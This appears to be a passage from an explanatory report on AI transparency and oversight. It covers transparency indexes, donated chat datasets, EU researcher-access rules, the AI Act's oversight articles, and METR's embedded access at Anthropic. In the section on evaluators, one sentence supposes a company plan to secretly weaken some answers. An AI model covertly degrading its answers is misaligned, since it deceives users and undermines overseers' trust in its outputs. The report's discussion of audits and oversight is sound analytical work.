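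The index describes mid-2025, and OpenAI has published much more about usage since then. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed 13 organisations, found that the leaders had made significant progress on sharing usage information, but others often lagged. According to the report, the public now knows more than ever about how people use AI, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

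The index's overall average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Much of the fall may come from harder questions rather than less openness, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) also advises caution in interpreting the fall. The evidence is clearer that companies have become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

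A provider could get a perfect score without disclosing what the tenant most needs to know, because none of the 100 indicators covers the share of everyday answers that are wrong or the share of errors that users notice. The closest indicator requires a summary of the main kinds of user feedback, which covers only problems that somebody noticed.

Published information can also be too scattered to use. For the six companies that didn't submit reports, the index team searched public documents and had an AI agent do the same. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed. If specialists miss that much, a tenant has little chance of finding it all. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns companies' long safety documents into trading cards, so that people can compare models and see gaps in what companies report. The cards make existing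 disclosures easier to use, but they can't supply an error rate that a company never published.

### Donated and public conversations

Aggregate statistics rarely help with the answer gap, because a count of contract summaries doesn't show how many were wrong. To find the errors, an expert has to compare each summary with its contract. Outsiders can get such pairs of source and output from public collections like WildChat and SWE-chat, or from people who donate their chat histories.

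The provider doesn't choose what goes into these collections, so it can't leave out unflattering material. They have already allowed some independent checking. SWE-chat, for instance, reported a much lower figure than Anthropic's for how often Claude Code stops to ask a question.

Once a collection of donated conversations is public, developers can train on it, and a new model may then do better on those conversations than on fresh ones. As with SWE-chat, the donors also may not be typical users.

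Donated documents can also expose people other than the donor. A tenant can agree to share her lease, but it also contains her landlord's name and address and the rent he charges, and he hasn't agreed to share them. Software can remove names, but a commercial lease may still be easy to recognise from the property it describes. Researchers therefore have to choose between publishing the collection, which lets anyone check their work, and keeping it in a secure facility, which protects people better.

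### Researcher access under European law

In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) argue that regulators should require AI companies to give vetted researchers access. They point to the UK's Office for National Statistics, which receives anonymised payment data from card companies and publishes it for research. They also warn that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would threaten political freedom, and mention the option of monitoring only businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries.

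The European Union already has a law of this kind for large online platforms. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can apply for internal data to study systemic risks, such as harm to public health or elections. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show they can keep the data secure. A national regulator passes the request to the company, which can ask for changes if access would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

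Article 40 applies only to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot is covered if it is part of a designated service or if the Commission designates it separately. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, and the Commission said it was assessing the figure.

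The duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, not as soon as the service passes the threshold. Until then, researchers have no right under Article 40 to ask for a chatbot's logs. If the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, it would also be unclear whether the designation covered a lease summary, which involves no search.

Even with access, a researcher would have to show that her question concerns a systemic risk. Asking how often people act on wrong medical answers would probably qualify, but asking how often the model misses renewal clauses might not, although that question matters more to the tenant.

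### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating users' ability to check, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for hiring, credit scoring and some decisions in education, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Three articles divide the work between the provider and the "deployer", the organisation or person using the system professionally:

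- **Article 13** requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The instructions must state its intended purpose, its accuracy and the limits of that accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight.
- **Article 14** requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it.
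- **Article 26** requires deployers to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

An employer using a high-risk hiring tool would therefore be entitled to much of the information that NTIA found missing further down the chain. The Act also names automation bias, which few laws do. But Article 14 requires only that systems be designed so that people can oversee them, and it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could give reviewers clear instructions, a warning and a stop button, and they could still approve most of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did.

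None of the three articles covers the tenant's lease summary, because summarising a private contract isn't on the list of high-risk uses. They also don't entitle a job applicant to the accuracy figures for the tool that ranked her. Those figures go to the employer, though Article 26 requires employers to tell applicants that they are using such a system.

The duties also don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most listed uses. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, July 2026). Wan and colleagues observe that the Act requires providers of the general-purpose models behind chatbots to disclose little to the public beyond a summary of the training data.

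### Evaluators with access to internal records

An auditor inside the company can see things that no label or data set would reveal, such as a plan to secretly weaken some answers. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

Anthropic announced the first such team on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six employees of METR, the research organisation that ran the developer trials described earlier, now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. For OpenAI, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* mentions only a promise to take a similar approach.

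Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators three levels of access, and the most important difference between them is the right to publish. At the lowest level, evaluators examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At this level, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. At the middle level, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator at the top level, has access like an employee's.

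Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, with less access.

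These terms came out of a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. An evaluator may need the information a company most wants to protect in order to judge a risk, so this conflict will probably return with every report.

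The independent evaluators at Anthropic still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes are high enough. The METR team also can't discuss its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

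The exclusion of customer data matters most for user oversight. If it covers ordinary chats, as it appears to, METR can examine how Anthropic measured disempowerment or catch rates, but can't reread the conversations and rate them again. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that the best-informed outsiders in the industry still have to trust Anthropic's account of what its users do.

Outside evaluators may also lack independence. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include no financial stake in the company and no dependence on it, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and an organisation that wants to keep its access has some reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority, and the bank can't refuse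 them.

Six people can also examine only a fraction of what a company like Anthropic does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell welcomed the step but called it a pilot. He expected keeping up with internal documents to take most of the team's capacity. In the same article, John Strand, who runs another security firm, called the step the best news he had seen all week. Neither had seen any results, and METR has not yet had time to publish any under the new terms.

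Illinois SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers from 2028, which would make outside scrutiny depend less on a company's goodwill. Their usefulness to users will depend on what the auditors examine. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its own plan for preventing catastrophes, a company could pass even if its chatbot omitted one in twelve renewal clauses.

### Whose check does each remedy improve?

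Some of these remedies help users check for themselves, while others let an institution, such as a regulator, research group or auditor, check on their behalf.

| Remedy | What an individual user can do with it | What an institution can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates by task | Decide which answers to check | Compare providers or set a minimum standard |
| Change notices | Stop relying on past experience | Repeat its tests at the right time |
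| Her own checking record | Notice that she has stopped reading | Very little, unless she shares it |
| Aggregate usage data | Very little | Find the tasks where people seldom check |
| Donated conversations | Very little | Measure error rates without the provider's help |
| Internal audits | Judge how far to trust the provider's claims | Find secret changes and untested claims |

Help for individuals reaches only those who use it. Suppose 1,000 tenants ask for summaries and 80 summaries omit an important clause. A warning label persuades one tenant in ten to read the lease, and those who read it find 60% of the omissions. The label then saves about five tenants from an unpleasant surprise. An audit that led the provider to halve its error rate would save 40, including people who never read labels. (All these figures are invented.)

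However, if the provider improved only on the kind of lease the auditors used, the audit might not help any tenants. They would be worse off than before if they stopped reading their leases because of the good result. The label would still have some value, because it prompts people to read the lease itself, which contains the missing clause.

The tenant also has to take the audit on trust, because she can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one any better than she could judge the summary. METR's right to object publicly to redactions helps a little, since journalists and other experts can follow up on its objections for her.

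Auditors also need to hear from users, because the tenant who owes three years' rent knows about an error that may not appear in any internal record. Stein and Dunlop note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it comes with standard corrective actions. For AI, users could fill out a complaint form that goes to the provider and, with their permission, to the outside evaluator, and a set number of similar complaints could require a new test.
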